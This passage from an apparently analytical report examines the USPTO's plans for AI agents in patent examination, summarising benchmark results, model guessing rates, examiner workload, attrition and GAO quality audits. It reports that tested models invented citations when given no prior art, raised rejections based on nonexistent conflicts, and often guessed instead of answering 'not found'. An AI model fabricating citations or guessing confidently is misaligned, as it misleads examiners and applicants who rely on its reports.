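The condition also doesn't specify who may do the auditing. The USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) warned that AI systems can undermine public trust if they are opaque and escape human oversight. IPWatchdog quotes a commenter saying that "not nearly enough information has been made public" about the office's internal use of AI. A rule like the one that puts Similarity Search results on record could require the public file to show which parts of an office action began as AI drafts. Lawyers would then know which parts to check more closely, though some might attack a sound rejection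 simply because AI helped write it.

### When the office would expand the pilots

Schindler said in April that the office would deploy tools only where they demonstrably helped examiners, while "preserving the patent examiner's authorship and judgment". Snell & Wilmer lists four measures: time saved on routine assembly, the clarity of first actions, changes in RCEs and in filings after a final rejection, and examiner satisfaction. The firm gives no target values, so it is unclear how much improvement would be enough.

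Time saved is the easiest to measure, as long as the office includes the time spent checking and correcting drafts. Reviewers could judge clarity by scoring first actions without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. Satisfaction helps show whether examiners would choose the tool, but they could be happy with one that writes fluent text even if it often cites the wrong passage.

RCEs are a better guide to whether the office actions worked, since clearer actions should leave fewer disputes unsettled. But RCEs take a long time to appear. If an examiner had issued a first action with AI help in October 2026, the applicant could have replied in January 2027 and received a final rejection in the spring. The RCE might not have arrived until summer, after the 12 months of pilots had ended.

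This measure also conflicts with how the office planned to run the pilots. The office said they would take place in isolated environments, and examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination. A draft that never reaches an applicant cannot lead to an RCE, so the office will have to let some examiners send out AI-assisted office actions on real applications before it can use this measure.

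None of the four measures directly counts wrong decisions. A tool that led examiners to allow too many claims would probably score well on all of them, because applicants whose claims are allowed have little reason to file requests for continued examination. The office could add a second review of a random sample of allowed claims, with a new search for prior art. Those reviews would have to be reliable. In 2025, GAO recommended that the office address limitations in its supervisors' quality reviews and formalize how it manages pilots.

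## How well AI performs examination tasks in tests and at other patent offices

The patent office does not appear to have published results from its trials of AI drafting, so the best evidence on what agents can do in examination comes from outside researchers. In 2026 several teams gave language models real patent cases and compared their output with that of examiners or other experts. In the test closest to a full examination, the best agents usually reached the same decision as the examiner but found less than half of the prior art the examiner had cited.

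### Searching a million patents

PatEx-Bench, the test in *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is built from 1,000 US applications and the first office action on each. An agent receives the application as filed and can search about a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers, all older than the application. It can search by keyword, rank documents by the words they share with the query, or use vectors to find similar documents. The results show little more than titles and abstracts, so the agent has to open a document to read its claims. It has 50 steps to write an office action and list the documents it relied on.

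The researchers made sure the collection held every document the examiners had cited. They then measured how many of those documents each agent found, opened and used.

| Model | Found | Opened | Used | Same decision as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% | 85.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.4% | 29.4% | 28.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.6% | 28.7% | 26.2% | 86.6% |
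| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% | 87.6% |

Of every 100 documents that examiners cited, Claude Opus 5 failed to find about 51 in its searches. It found another 13 but didn't open them, and it opened three more without using them.

The 13 unopened documents are still a concern because they were in the agent's search results. In the fishing lure example, the abstract of the life-jacket patent might describe only a rescue lamp, with the water-activated switch mentioned only in the full text. An agent that judged the patent by its abstract would miss the switch and reject the document as irrelevant. Wang and colleagues describe a real case in which an agent's search returned the examiner's document, but the agent never opened it. The agent's office action then left out one of the legal grounds for rejection.

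The agents were not clearly better than a good search tool used alone. PatEmbed-Large, a similarity search model made for patents, put 23% of the patents examiners had cited in its first ten results and 46% in its first 100. Claude Opus 5 managed 19% and 46%. But it searched with a weaker similarity model, which by itself put only 32% in its first 100 results, so the agent's repeated searching added a good deal. A better search model might help an agent further, but a very small agent given PatEmbed-Large found slightly more of the cited documents and used slightly fewer.

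The ASAP! pilot sent applicants lists of up to ten documents, so the figure for the first ten results is relevant to it. If the office's tool performs about as well as PatEmbed-Large, a typical list would leave out about three-quarters of the patents that the examiner later cites. The office also searches a much larger collection, which makes the task harder.

The researchers improved a small model by training it on about 3,000 searches, the best of 10,000 that GLM-5.3 had carried out. The share of cited documents that the small model found rose from 23% to 39%, and the share it used rose from 12% to 18%. Training on 3,000 searches picked at random left the share it used at 12%. The patent office has records of far more searches by its own examiners, so it could try the same method. A model this small can also run on an office's own computers, which would make it easier to keep unpublished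 applications secret.

### Same model, different software

In a second test, most agents found much less. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers eight kinds of patent work with 510 cases. The team works for Patsnap, which sells patent search software, and its agents used a commercial search service. In the 80 novelty cases, an agent reads a technical description and returns a ranked list of earlier patents.

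The team ran seven models in four harnesses, the programs that pass a model's requests to its tools and return the results. One model did not work in one harness, which left 27 combinations. The best, GLM-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex harness, found 42.3% of the documents in the answer key. Twenty-two of the combinations found less than 20%.

The harness mattered about as much as the model. GLM-5.3 found only 12.1% in a harness called Hermes. Claude Opus 5 found 19.4% in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 1.1% in another called OpenClaw. Some of these gaps may reflect software failures more than poor searching, because cases that still failed after three retries counted toward the score. The patent office should test the complete system that examiners will use, because a model that does well elsewhere may not do as well once it is connected to the office's own search tools.

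### Matching a claim to the prior art

Claim mapping, which matches each part of a claim to the prior art, is one of the first functions the USPTO planned to pilot. Hu and colleagues tested it on 30 cases. In each case, patent experts had marked the technical features, decided whether an earlier document disclosed each one, and noted the words that supported their decision.

Claude Opus 5 got the highest F1 score, 55.1 out of 100. F1 falls when an agent misses something or adds something wrong. In Claude Code, the same model scored 18.5 points lower on matching features to evidence than on picking the features out of the text. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was 17 points.

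Agents can therefore split the lure claim into body, lamp and switch more reliably than they can tell whether "fixed at the tail of the body" describes a lamp inside the body. Misjudging that phrase was the most serious error in the worked example of a rejection above. Thirty cases are too few to rank the models precisely, but six of the seven models showed this gap, and the part of the table they are worse at is the part that takes an examiner longest to check.

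### Agreeing with the examiner's decision

Claude Opus 5 matched the examiner's decision in 87% of the PatEx-Bench cases. That may not show near-expert performance, because examiners reject most applications in the first action. If they had rejected 85% of the applications in this set, a program that rejected every application without reading it would score 85%. Ten of the 13 models scored between 81% and 88%. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that used less than a fifth of the cited documents, scored highest.

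An agent can also agree with the examiner for a bad reason. If it rejected the lure by citing a plain wooden lure with no lamp, it would get credit for the decision, but the applicant's lawyer would easily defeat the rejection. The agents did much worse at naming the right legal grounds, with a best score of 56.9 out of 100. Wang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the decision does not capture the quality of an examination.

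Such a score is more informative when the set of cases is more balanced. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,658 claims from European applications, half of them novel, so a program that always gave the same answer would be right only half the time. The model must also find the relevant passages in the closest earlier document and identify the new features, so a lucky guess about whether a claim is novel earns only part of the credit.

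### Writing the office action

*PatRe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test that shares several researchers with PatEx-Bench, looks more closely at the writing. The researchers collected the full correspondence on 480 recent US patents and had models write the office actions. The models did this without any prior art, with the documents cited in the real case, and with a mixture of real citations and search results.

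The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the same type of office action as the examiner (such as an allowance, a first rejection or a final rejection) 52.8% of the time. Every case had ended in a patent, so about 45% of the office actions in the collection were allowances, and a program that always allowed the claims would have scored almost as well. Supplying the prior art from the real case did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% with it and 50.0% with no prior art.

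The models often rejected claims that the examiner had allowed, citing conflicts with the prior art that did not exist. The study also compared the legal grounds in the models' office actions with those in the real ones.

| Legal test | False alarms | Real problems missed |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility (section 101) | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| Novelty (section 102) | 47.5% | 40.3% |
| Non-obviousness (section 103) | 47.6% | 7.6% |
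| Description and clarity (section 112) | 60.0% | 19.9% |

The models rarely missed an obviousness problem because they raised obviousness so readily. If examiners sent out such drafts unchanged, their exchanges with applicants would grow longer, when the office hopes to shorten them. Eligibility had the worst results in both columns, yet it is on the office's initial list for the pilots.

The drafts were also much better written than reasoned. With the real citations supplied, GPT-5-mini scored 7.8 out of 10 for both style and clarity, but only 3.1 for soundness. Another language model gave these marks, and their correlation with the marks of three human experts was 0.68, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That makes them a reasonable guide to large differences like this one, though not to small ones. An examiner in a hurry might wrongly take such fluent writing as a sign of sound analysis.

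The same models seemed far better at arguing the applicant's side. GPT-5-mini scored 8.7 for soundness when it replied to a rejection. This may be an easier job, because the rejection sets out the points to answer. But Hu and colleagues set newer models a similar task and marked the replies against detailed criteria that patent experts had reviewed, with a pass mark of 80. No reply passed in 21 of the 27 combinations, and only 22.5% passed in the best one. The two teams used different cases, but stricter marking probably explains much of the difference. The office would also have to decide how strictly to mark drafts in its own pilots. If it asked only a general question about quality, drafts that a careful expert would send back could get high marks.

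### How old the tested models are

All of these results are somewhat out of date. *PatRe* used the oldest models. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out in 2025 and were smaller, cheaper versions even then. The two October tests used much stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but newer versions of those have also come out.

The patent test scores probably understate what an agent could do in December 2026, because the tests included none of the four models that recently ranked first or second in the overall index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 was first and GPT-6 Astra second on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

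The PatEx-Bench results give a rough idea of how fast agents are improving at this task. The share of examiners' cited documents that the agents used rose from 26.2% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 32.4% with Claude Opus 5, and from 24.1% with Qwen3.7-Max to 29.1% with Qwen3.8-Max. Another gain of that size would still leave the best agent below 40%. Progress could well be faster, since AI has recently improved quickly in other fields, but testing this would require running newer models on the same cases.

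### Past decisions as the answer key

An AI tool can do good work and still score low on most of these tests, because they treat the examiner's citations as the right answer. An examiner can stop searching after finding enough to reject the claims, so documents the examiner did not cite might support the rejection equally well.

Suppose the examiner rejected the lure by combining the lighted lure with the life-jacket lamp, and an agent combines the lighted lure with a diver's flashlight that turns on in water. The agent scores 50% because it found one of the examiner's two documents, even though its rejection may be just as good, or better if the flashlight patent describes the switch more clearly.

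The tests also lack a human score for comparison, because nobody gave the 1,000 PatEx-Bench applications to a second group of examiners. Claude Opus 5's 32.4% would be close to human performance if a second examiner, working independently, cited only 40% of the same documents, but far behind if that examiner cited 80%. Without this comparison, it is hard to say whether agents are nearly ready to do examiners' searches.

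Inventors often apply for patents on the same invention in several countries, so Hu and colleagues merged the most damaging citations from examiners at different offices into the answer key for their novelty cases. An agent gets credit for a document that any of those examiners found. But it must find every document for full marks, even though perhaps no single examiner did. This is probably one reason the scores are low.

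Examiners' decisions can also be wrong, as successful appeals show. A first action is especially uncertain because the applicant hasn't replied yet. If the examiner made a weak rejection and withdrew it after the reply, an agent that correctly allowed the claims at the start would lose marks.

Decisions from contested cases make a better answer key, since both sides could argue about the documents. Hu and colleagues used such decisions for another 80 cases, in which the agent looks for prior art to challenge a granted patent. Claude Opus 5 in the Hermes harness found 55.0% of the documents in these cases, compared with 21.6% in the novelty cases. The better answer key may explain some of the difference, but so may the task, because the agent could read a finished patent and its claims.

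A different weakness could make the scores too high. Language models are trained on public text, which may include the records in the test. Office actions are public once an application is published, and patents list the documents that examiners considered. PatEx-Bench hides later documents from the search tools, but it can't remove them from what a model learned in training. That training probably didn't help much with the citations, since even the best agent missed half of them. It could have helped more with the decisions, because a model may have learned which inventions were patented.

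The patent office could avoid most of these problems by testing an agent on some of its hundreds of thousands of unpublished applications, which no outside model can have been trained on. It could run the agent in a secure system just before an examiner starts work on each application. A second examiner could then judge all the documents cited by the agent or the first examiner, without knowing which of them cited each one. Reviewing 200 applications at four hours each would take 800 hours, or about half a year of one examiner's examination time. That time would cost little compared with what the office has already spent on AI search.

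### When a model does not know

Sometimes a good answer to an examiner's question is "not found". Artificial Analysis measures how readily models decline to answer with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on many subjects. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as how often it guessed instead of declining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

| Model | Guessed when it did not know | Published |
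|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures from the firm's article on the GPT-6.2 models. The newest models are not the most cautious, so the office can't count on an upgrade to reduce guessing.

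The guessing rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. The overall score on this test is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* explains that a model loses nothing by declining. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a guessing rate of 50%, which works out to about 65% correct, 17% wrong and 17% declined. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% correct and about 5% wrong, and declined the other 37%. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

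The more cautious model could be the better choice for an examiner, even though it has less knowledge. If the lighted-lure patent never shows a lamp inside the body, a cautious agent reports "not found", and the examiner can look elsewhere. An agent that guesses may instead offer the nearest passage as a match, as in the worked example. A reliable "not found" also saves checking time, because the examiner can concentrate on the weak rows.

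These rates do not directly predict how often an examiner's agent would cite wrongly, because AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows, whereas the agent can open the patent and read it. The *PatRe* results suggest that access to the documents matters a great deal. Models given no prior art often invented citations, and their citations were most accurate when they had the documents from the real case. Software can catch invented citations, so a model's tendency to guess matters most when it cites a real passage that doesn't support the point.

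Since Scout offers a choice of models, the office could run its own version of this test with questions about patents, including many where the correct answer is that the document doesn't show the feature. It could then steer examiners toward the models that give that answer when it is correct.

### People working with the tools

The office plans to have examiners work with the agent, but none of these tests includes an examiner doing so. The best-known experiment on people and AI search is now old. In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (2020), Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal had people search for prior art with either a machine learning tool or a traditional keyword search, and gave some of them expert guidance.

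The machine learning tool tended to return documents whose wording resembled the claims. This is a problem when an applicant describes something familiar in unusual words, whether by accident or to make the prior art harder to find. People needed to know the field to get from those results to the most relevant documents. The researchers also found that skills suited to the newer kind of tool helped, so expertise in the older method was not enough.

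Current models handle unusual wording far better than the tools of 2020, so the first finding may be weaker now. The point about expertise still applies to Similarity Search, which works better when the examiner knows which part of the invention to emphasize. If the same is true of agents, they would help experienced examiners more than new ones, even though new examiners get the most hours per application and so have the most time to save.

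Newer evidence on writing applications comes from current and former in-house lawyers at Google and Meta, who told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patents drafted by AI, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Both companies develop AI, and a conference remark is weaker evidence than a published experiment. But the lawyers' claim is fairly consistent with the results of Hu and colleagues, whose best agent wrote acceptable drafts in 76.7% of 60 cases. The agents were weakest at dependent claims, the narrower claims that an applicant can fall back on if the examiner rejects the broadest one.

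AI may therefore be better at writing applications than at examining them. If AI makes applications cheaper to write, the office could receive more of them, and the backlog would take longer to clear.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which working examiners use a current AI agent. Such an experiment would measure how many hours an examiner saves after checking the agent's work, which is the most important question for the one-year plan.

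### The European and Japanese offices

The European Patent Office (EPO) is also expanding its use of AI in examination. Kim's *유럽 특허청, AI 활용 특허심사 본격화* (2026), a July article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports on the EPO's Quality Action Plan 2026 and the annual meeting of its advisory committee. The EPO intends AI to make examination better and more efficient, but examiners will still decide whether to grant a patent, an approach it calls "human-centric". The USPTO similarly says the examiner remains the author of record.

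The promise may be easier to keep in Europe, where a division of three examiners is normally responsible for deciding whether to grant or refuse a patent. One of them does most of the work, but the other two are formally required to consider the result. In the United States, a single primary examiner can sign an office action. A second or third reader provides another chance to catch an error, but doesn't guarantee that anybody checks the AI's citations.

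The EPO does not appear to have published figures on how much time its AI tools save or how they affect the quality of its patents, so the USPTO can't yet use the EPO's experience to judge whether a one-year review is realistic.

The Japan Patent Office sponsored *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025), a study of whether AI can judge novelty by comparing a claim with the prior art. Sponsoring a study is a much smaller step than giving examiners a tool, but it lets an office learn about a model's errors before they affect applicants.

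Applicants file many of the same inventions in the United States, Europe and Japan, so the offices can learn from one another. If European examiners started to cite important documents that US examiners had missed on the same inventions more often after receiving a new AI tool, the USPTO would have good evidence that the tool improves the search.

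## Examiner workload, departures and patent quality

If agents save examiners time, the office can let examiners review each application more carefully or require them to finish more applications. Since 2025 it has been asking them to finish more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at the effects in April 2025, before the latest increase in workload, and again in November 2026, about a year after it.

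### More work and less training

Since October 2025, an examiner has had to complete 100% of the assigned work to earn a "fully successful" rating, up from 95%. An examiner who only just met the old standard must now do about 5% more work in the same hours, which effectively cuts the time for an average application from 21 hours to 20. Many examiners already did more than 100%, often to earn a bonus, so the office's total output should rise by less than 5%.

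The office has also cut training, according to GAO's November audit, *Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*. Training hours reduce the number of applications an examiner must finish, so cutting training raises that number. If about 9,000 examiners each had 20 fewer hours of training a year, together they could finish 9,000 more applications, about one week's worth of new filings.

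The effect of less training is harder to measure. In most of the focus groups for GAO's April audit, *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality* (2025), examiners wanted more training in their own technologies. One said that CRISPR, a gene-editing method, was not prevalent when they earned their degree. Examiners also complained that the office's routing system sends them applications outside their field. Getting an application reassigned takes so much time that they often examine it anyway, and have to teach themselves the subject first.

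### Why examiners leave

Attrition, the share of examiners who leave in a year, rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025. In an office of 9,000 examiners, that is an increase from about 260 departures a year to about 680.

The office currently clears around 520,000 new applications a year, or about 58 per examiner. If it did not replace the 420 extra people who leave, it would clear about 24,000 fewer applications the next year. That is about two-thirds of the backlog's current annual decrease.

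Hiring replacements solves only part of the problem, because new examiners are slower and a primary examiner has to check their work. New examiners may also leave within a few years. From 2002 through 2006, the office lost nearly one examiner for every two it hired, and 70% of those who left had worked there for less than five years.

In interviews for GAO's November audit, the examiners' union and former officials warned that the office might not be able to sustain its current push to clear applications, and that the push could be one reason so many examiners leave. MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention* also reported that heavier workloads may have caused more examiners to leave.

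The timing only partly supports this. Attrition had already reached 7.6% in fiscal 2025, which ended the day before the higher production requirement took effect, so the requirement can't explain most of that rise. Attrition was still 7.6% over the 12 months to August 2026, and the extra work may be one reason it hasn't fallen.

Fiscal 2020 is also a poor year for comparison, because it included the first months of the pandemic, when few people in any job wanted to quit. Comparing with the years before 2020 would better show how unusual 7.6% is.

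Examiners had other reasons to leave in 2025. *USPTO update eleven months into the new administration* (Sughrue, 2025), a law firm's review of the year, mentions pressure to end remote work. The examiners' union, the Patent Office Professional Association, has fought the office over telework for other employees it represents. In June 2026, an arbitrator found that the office broke federal labor law by ending those employees' telework without first bargaining over the effects (Esfandiari, 2026, *Arbitrator Rules USPTO Violated Federal Labor Law by Eliminating Non-Patents Employee Telework*). The ruling does not cover patent examiners, and those who work from home may wonder how long they can continue.

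### Hiring enough to grow

The office wanted to hire more than 1,600 examiners in fiscal 2025. Sughrue reports that a government-wide hiring freeze and high attrition hindered this plan, and that the number of examiners fell from 8,599 in fiscal 2024 to 8,516 in March 2025. GAO gives a higher figure for the end of fiscal 2024, 8,944, so the two sources probably count examiners differently.

The office had also frozen hiring in the 2009 downturn, when its fee income fell and it suspended training and cut overtime. By May 2010 it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced only nine, according to Kappos, then its director. That freeze was a response to a shortage of money, whereas the 2025 freeze saved taxpayers nothing at the patent office, because applicants' fees pay all of its costs.

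Hiring has since resumed. The office plans to hire about 900 examiners and then about 1,100, and said in April 2026 that it was about halfway to its hiring goal. If the two figures are yearly totals and about 680 examiners keep leaving each year, the office would gain a net 220 or so examiners in the first year and 420 in the second. If attrition returned to the 2020 rate, it would gain about 640 and then 840.

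### The 2031 forecast

In September 2025, the office set a goal of reducing its backlog to under 599,000. GAO concluded that the office is unlikely to reach that goal before 2031 unless attrition falls, even with examiners doing more work. The audit's one recommendation addresses the risk that attrition stays high and examination gets worse.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. In August 2026 the backlog was about 157,000 applications above the goal, and it had been shrinking by about 35,000 a year since the end of fiscal 2025. At that pace, the office would reach the goal in early 2031.

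The backlog fell by about 50,000 applications in the eight months after January 2025, but by only 32,000 in the following 11 months. The slowdown began at about the time the production requirement went up, so the higher requirement was not enough to speed up work on new applications. Some of the slowdown is probably due to departures and to the time examiners spend on cases they have already started.

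Agents could change the forecast more than any likely fall in attrition. If they raised every examiner's output by 25%, as in the earlier example of four hours saved per application, the gain would roughly offset three years of departures, even if the office hired no one. The office has released nothing that suggests a gain that large. Examiners have had AI search tools since 2021, so the office's recent output already includes any time those tools save.

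If an agent makes the job easier, more examiners may stay. But if the office increases the required work by more than examiners can do in the time the agent saves, more may leave, and the office would lose the experienced people who are best at catching an agent's mistakes.

### Work that comes back as RCEs

From January 2025 to August 2026, the backlog fell by about 10%, but the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%. This is partly because examiners have been finishing the oldest cases, which raises the average, and partly because an application leaves the backlog at its first action, when much of the work may remain.

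Law360 reported in September that requests for continued examination (RCEs) had risen sharply in 2026. The office's forecast for fiscal 2027 implies roughly 25 RCEs for every 100 new applications. At that rate, 30,000 more first actions in a year could lead to about 7,500 more RCEs, most of them the next year or later. An RCE usually goes back to the examiner who already has the case, leaving that examiner less time for new applications.

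The full wait for a final decision is longer still if GAO used the office's usual measure, which leaves out applications with RCEs.

Examiners and applicants disagree about who causes the extra rounds. In a fiscal 2023 survey by the office, examiners said that applicants file very broad claims that hide the real invention, then amend them heavily after the first action. They believed that applicants do this to force an allowance, since the examiner has less time for the second round. Office officials instead told GAO that a company often doesn't know at first whether an invention will sell, so it spends little on the first set of claims and more once the product looks promising.

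Doreen Trujillo defended applicants in a comment on IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025), arguing that they generally start with the broadest claims they hope to get because competitors can easily design around narrow ones. For example, if the inventor of the lure claimed only a lamp with two bare contacts of a particular shape, a competitor could change the shape. On this view, the count system is at fault for giving examiners most of their credit for the first action, as if few claims would need amending.

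Agents could help with either problem. A tool that quickly searched heavily amended claims would be most useful in the second round. The office could also give examiners more counts for later rounds, but then it would have to accept fewer first actions.

### What examiners told the auditors

For the April 2025 audit, GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners, grouped by experience and technology. This is a small share of the workforce, and people in a group can influence one another. But the office's own surveys, sent to more than 700 randomly selected examiners twice a year, recorded many of the same complaints.

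Examiners said the office emphasizes output more than quality. They get bonuses for output and for meeting deadlines, but not for quality. In most of the groups, examiners said they often run out of time to complete a thorough search. Some thought they could find closer prior art if they had longer.

An examiner can ask a supervisor for extra hours, but all six groups said these are hard to get. One participant told GAO that "asking for additional time in my art unit is a cardinal sin", and another did not know it was possible. Those who get extra time typically receive one or two hours.

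Examiners in every group also described working without pay to meet their requirement. Some spend vacation days examining applications, which helps because leave lowers the requirement. GAO did not measure how common this is.

Unpaid work makes it harder to predict how agents would affect output. Suppose an examiner is allotted 20 hours for an application but spends 23. An agent that saves three hours would let the examiner stop working unpaid, but the office's output would not increase. If the office then cut the allotment to 17 hours to account for the time saved, the examiner would again work three hours unpaid.

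Agents might save examiners a lot of time reviewing the prior art that applicants submit. Applicants have to list the relevant prior art they know about in an information disclosure statement, and some lists contain hundreds of documents. The office asked 36 experienced examiners in its research and development unit to record how long they spent on these lists. When a list had more than 100 documents, about 41% of the reviews took three to four hours, while 29% took less than one hour.

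In a second test, one group of examiners decided whether the invention was patentable before reading the list. About 93% did not change their first office action after reading it, according to preliminary results reported by GAO. An agent that picked out the few documents worth reading could therefore save several hours on some applications. But the documents that changed the other 7% of decisions matter most, so the office should first check that the agent finds them.

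### Reviews that are hard to fail

The office's main check on individual examiners may not reveal overreliance on agents. Supervisors must review at least two office actions per examiner each quarter. They look for clear errors, meaning mistakes an examiner could not reasonably have made at the time. An examiner passes if the error rate is no higher than 6.49%.

The office calculates that rate by dividing the number of reviews that found an error by all the office actions the examiner wrote that year, including those nobody reviewed. An average examiner writes about 140. If a supervisor reviews eight of them and finds a clear error in every one, the error rate is 8 divided by 140, or 5.7%, and the examiner passes. The supervisor would have to find errors in ten reviews for the examiner to fail, but fewer than 20% of examiners get that many reviews in a year.

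GAO found other weaknesses in the reviews:

- Supervisors do not have to choose office actions at random. One examiner said that their supervisor lets them pick which ones to submit.
- A supervisor can leave an error out of the rate and coach the examiner instead.
- An office action with five errors counts the same as an office action with one.

About 84% of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings in fiscal 2023, but GAO concluded that the reviews likely overstate how well examiners meet the standards. The office could record every error and still let supervisors coach examiners, which is reasonable because people may learn more from a conversation than from a penalty. It could also divide the errors by the number of office actions reviewed, which would put the examiner in the example at 100%.

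David Lewis, commenting on IPWatchdog about the audit, questioned whether it is so terrible for an examiner to pass when every reviewed office action contains a mistake, since mistakes differ in number and seriousness. A minor slip in the reasoning may not affect the outcome. The reviews would be more useful if supervisors recorded how serious each error was, especially whether it led to a wrong allowance or rejection.

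A separate group, the Office of Patent Quality Assurance, reviews randomly selected office actions from across the agency. These reviews are a better guide to overall quality. In fiscal 2023, compliance with each of the four legal tests ranged from 92% to 98%, but only 84% of the office actions reviewed complied with all four.

The USPTO still reports the tests separately. It reported fiscal 2025 compliance of 97.9% for eligibility and 96.2% for novelty, against a target of 94% for each. GAO asked the office to set a goal for all four tests together, which would make small declines in each one harder to overlook.

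### Pilots and the decision to expand them

The office will also have to evaluate its AI pilots better than it did earlier ones. GAO reviewed 14 pilot programs that had been active since 2016, most of them unrelated to AI. All 14 had clear goals and 12 had a sound plan for collecting data, but seven had no criteria for deciding whether the results justified expanding the program.

According to the audit's summary, those seven pilots did not evaluate outcomes to inform decisions about expansion. This is a narrower claim than saying they had no evaluation at all. Eight of the 14 had a detailed plan for analyzing their results, four had a partial plan, and two had none.

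One of those two pilots, a test of electronic formats for chemical and biological data, began in 2005 and was still running when GAO did its review. The office had no record of the data or of how it planned to evaluate them, and everyone who started the pilot had left. High attrition makes such losses more likely.

The office agreed with all eight of the audit's recommendations, including one to write down how it creates and assesses pilots. Before piloting an AI drafting tool, the office could decide how many hours the tool must save examiners, after subtracting the time they spend checking its drafts, and how much the error rate may rise.

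### Time and the quality of patents

Each promotion at the patent office shortens the time an examiner gets for the same kind of application. In the best-known research on examiners' time, *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), the law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions and compared their decisions before and after.

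As examiners got less time, they scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that examiners were allowing claims they would have rejected with more time. Following the same examiners avoids comparing junior examiners with senior ones, who might differ in ability or strictness.

The study has limits. A promotion can also bring more independence, and an examiner who no longer needs a colleague's approval may allow more claims for that reason. Examiners also gain experience over the same years. The researchers accounted for experience, but they could not randomly assign some examiners fewer hours. Their data also come from before the office had its current AI tools. If an agent does four hours of an examiner's work, cutting four hours from the allotment may not reduce quality.

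The office tried the opposite in 2019, when it raised the average time per application by about 9%. The number of office actions that its reviewers found noncompliant then fell by 27%, from 2,708 in fiscal 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal 2023. This fits the research on promotions but is weaker evidence, because the number also depends on how many office actions the reviewers checked, and other rules changed in the same period. GAO said the office had not rigorously evaluated the effect.

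If 20 hours is the average after the increase, examiners gained about 1 hour 40 minutes per application. Examiners who had barely met the old production requirement lost about an hour of that when the requirement rose in 2025.

Patent office officials told GAO that giving examiners more time brings diminishing returns and that applicants seem satisfied with the present balance. But Frakes and Wasserman estimated in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) that the savings from fewer lawsuits and less correspondence would more than cover the cost of the extra time.

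Courts find about 40% of litigated patents invalid, according to a study cited in the April 2025 audit. But companies are more likely to fight weak patents and pay for licenses to strong ones, so this rate is a poor guide to the quality of the millions of patents that nobody challenges.

The patent office studied patents that its appeal board had overturned after other companies challenged them. It found that in most cases the examiner had never seen the prior art that the challengers used, probably because unfamiliar technology and terminology made it hard to find. Similarity search is meant to help with this problem. If agents improve that search, some of the benefit would appear only years later, when fewer patents are overturned.

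### Who gets the saved hours

The table gives the author's own estimates of what the office could do if an agent saved every examiner four of the 20 hours on an average application. They assume the number of examiners stays the same, 485,000 new applications arrive each year, and examiners finish new applications at the present rate unless their hours change.

| Use of the four hours | Hours allotted | New applications cleared a year | Time to reach 599,000 |
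|---|---|---|---|
| All for more careful examination | 20 | 520,000 | 4.5 years |
| Half for each | 18 | 578,000 | 1.7 years |
| All for more applications | 16 | 650,000 | 1 year |

If all four hours went to searching, an examiner could search for 12 to 14 hours instead of eight to ten. For the lure, the examiner would have time to look through old catalogs, marine safety equipment and foreign patents after the first search turned up nothing. The backlog wouldn't shrink any faster at first, but better first actions might later reduce the number of RCEs.

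Splitting the hours would slow the office somewhat, but it would still reach its backlog goal in under two years, and each examiner would have a two-hour margin if the agent saved less time than promised. If the allotment were cut to 16 hours, any shortfall in the time saved would reduce the time left for examination.

The office has made it fairly clear that it wants shorter waits. In April 2026, USPTO director John Squires said that "reduced wait time means money", citing office studies that valued a one-week reduction at about $35,000 for an average US company. The office also told GAO in 2025 that better tools, including AI, strengthen the search and offset the pressure on examiners' time, which is a reason to give examiners AI instead of more hours. In its reply to the same audit, the office called balancing quality, time and cost a "well-documented challenge", according to Bloomberg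 Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025).

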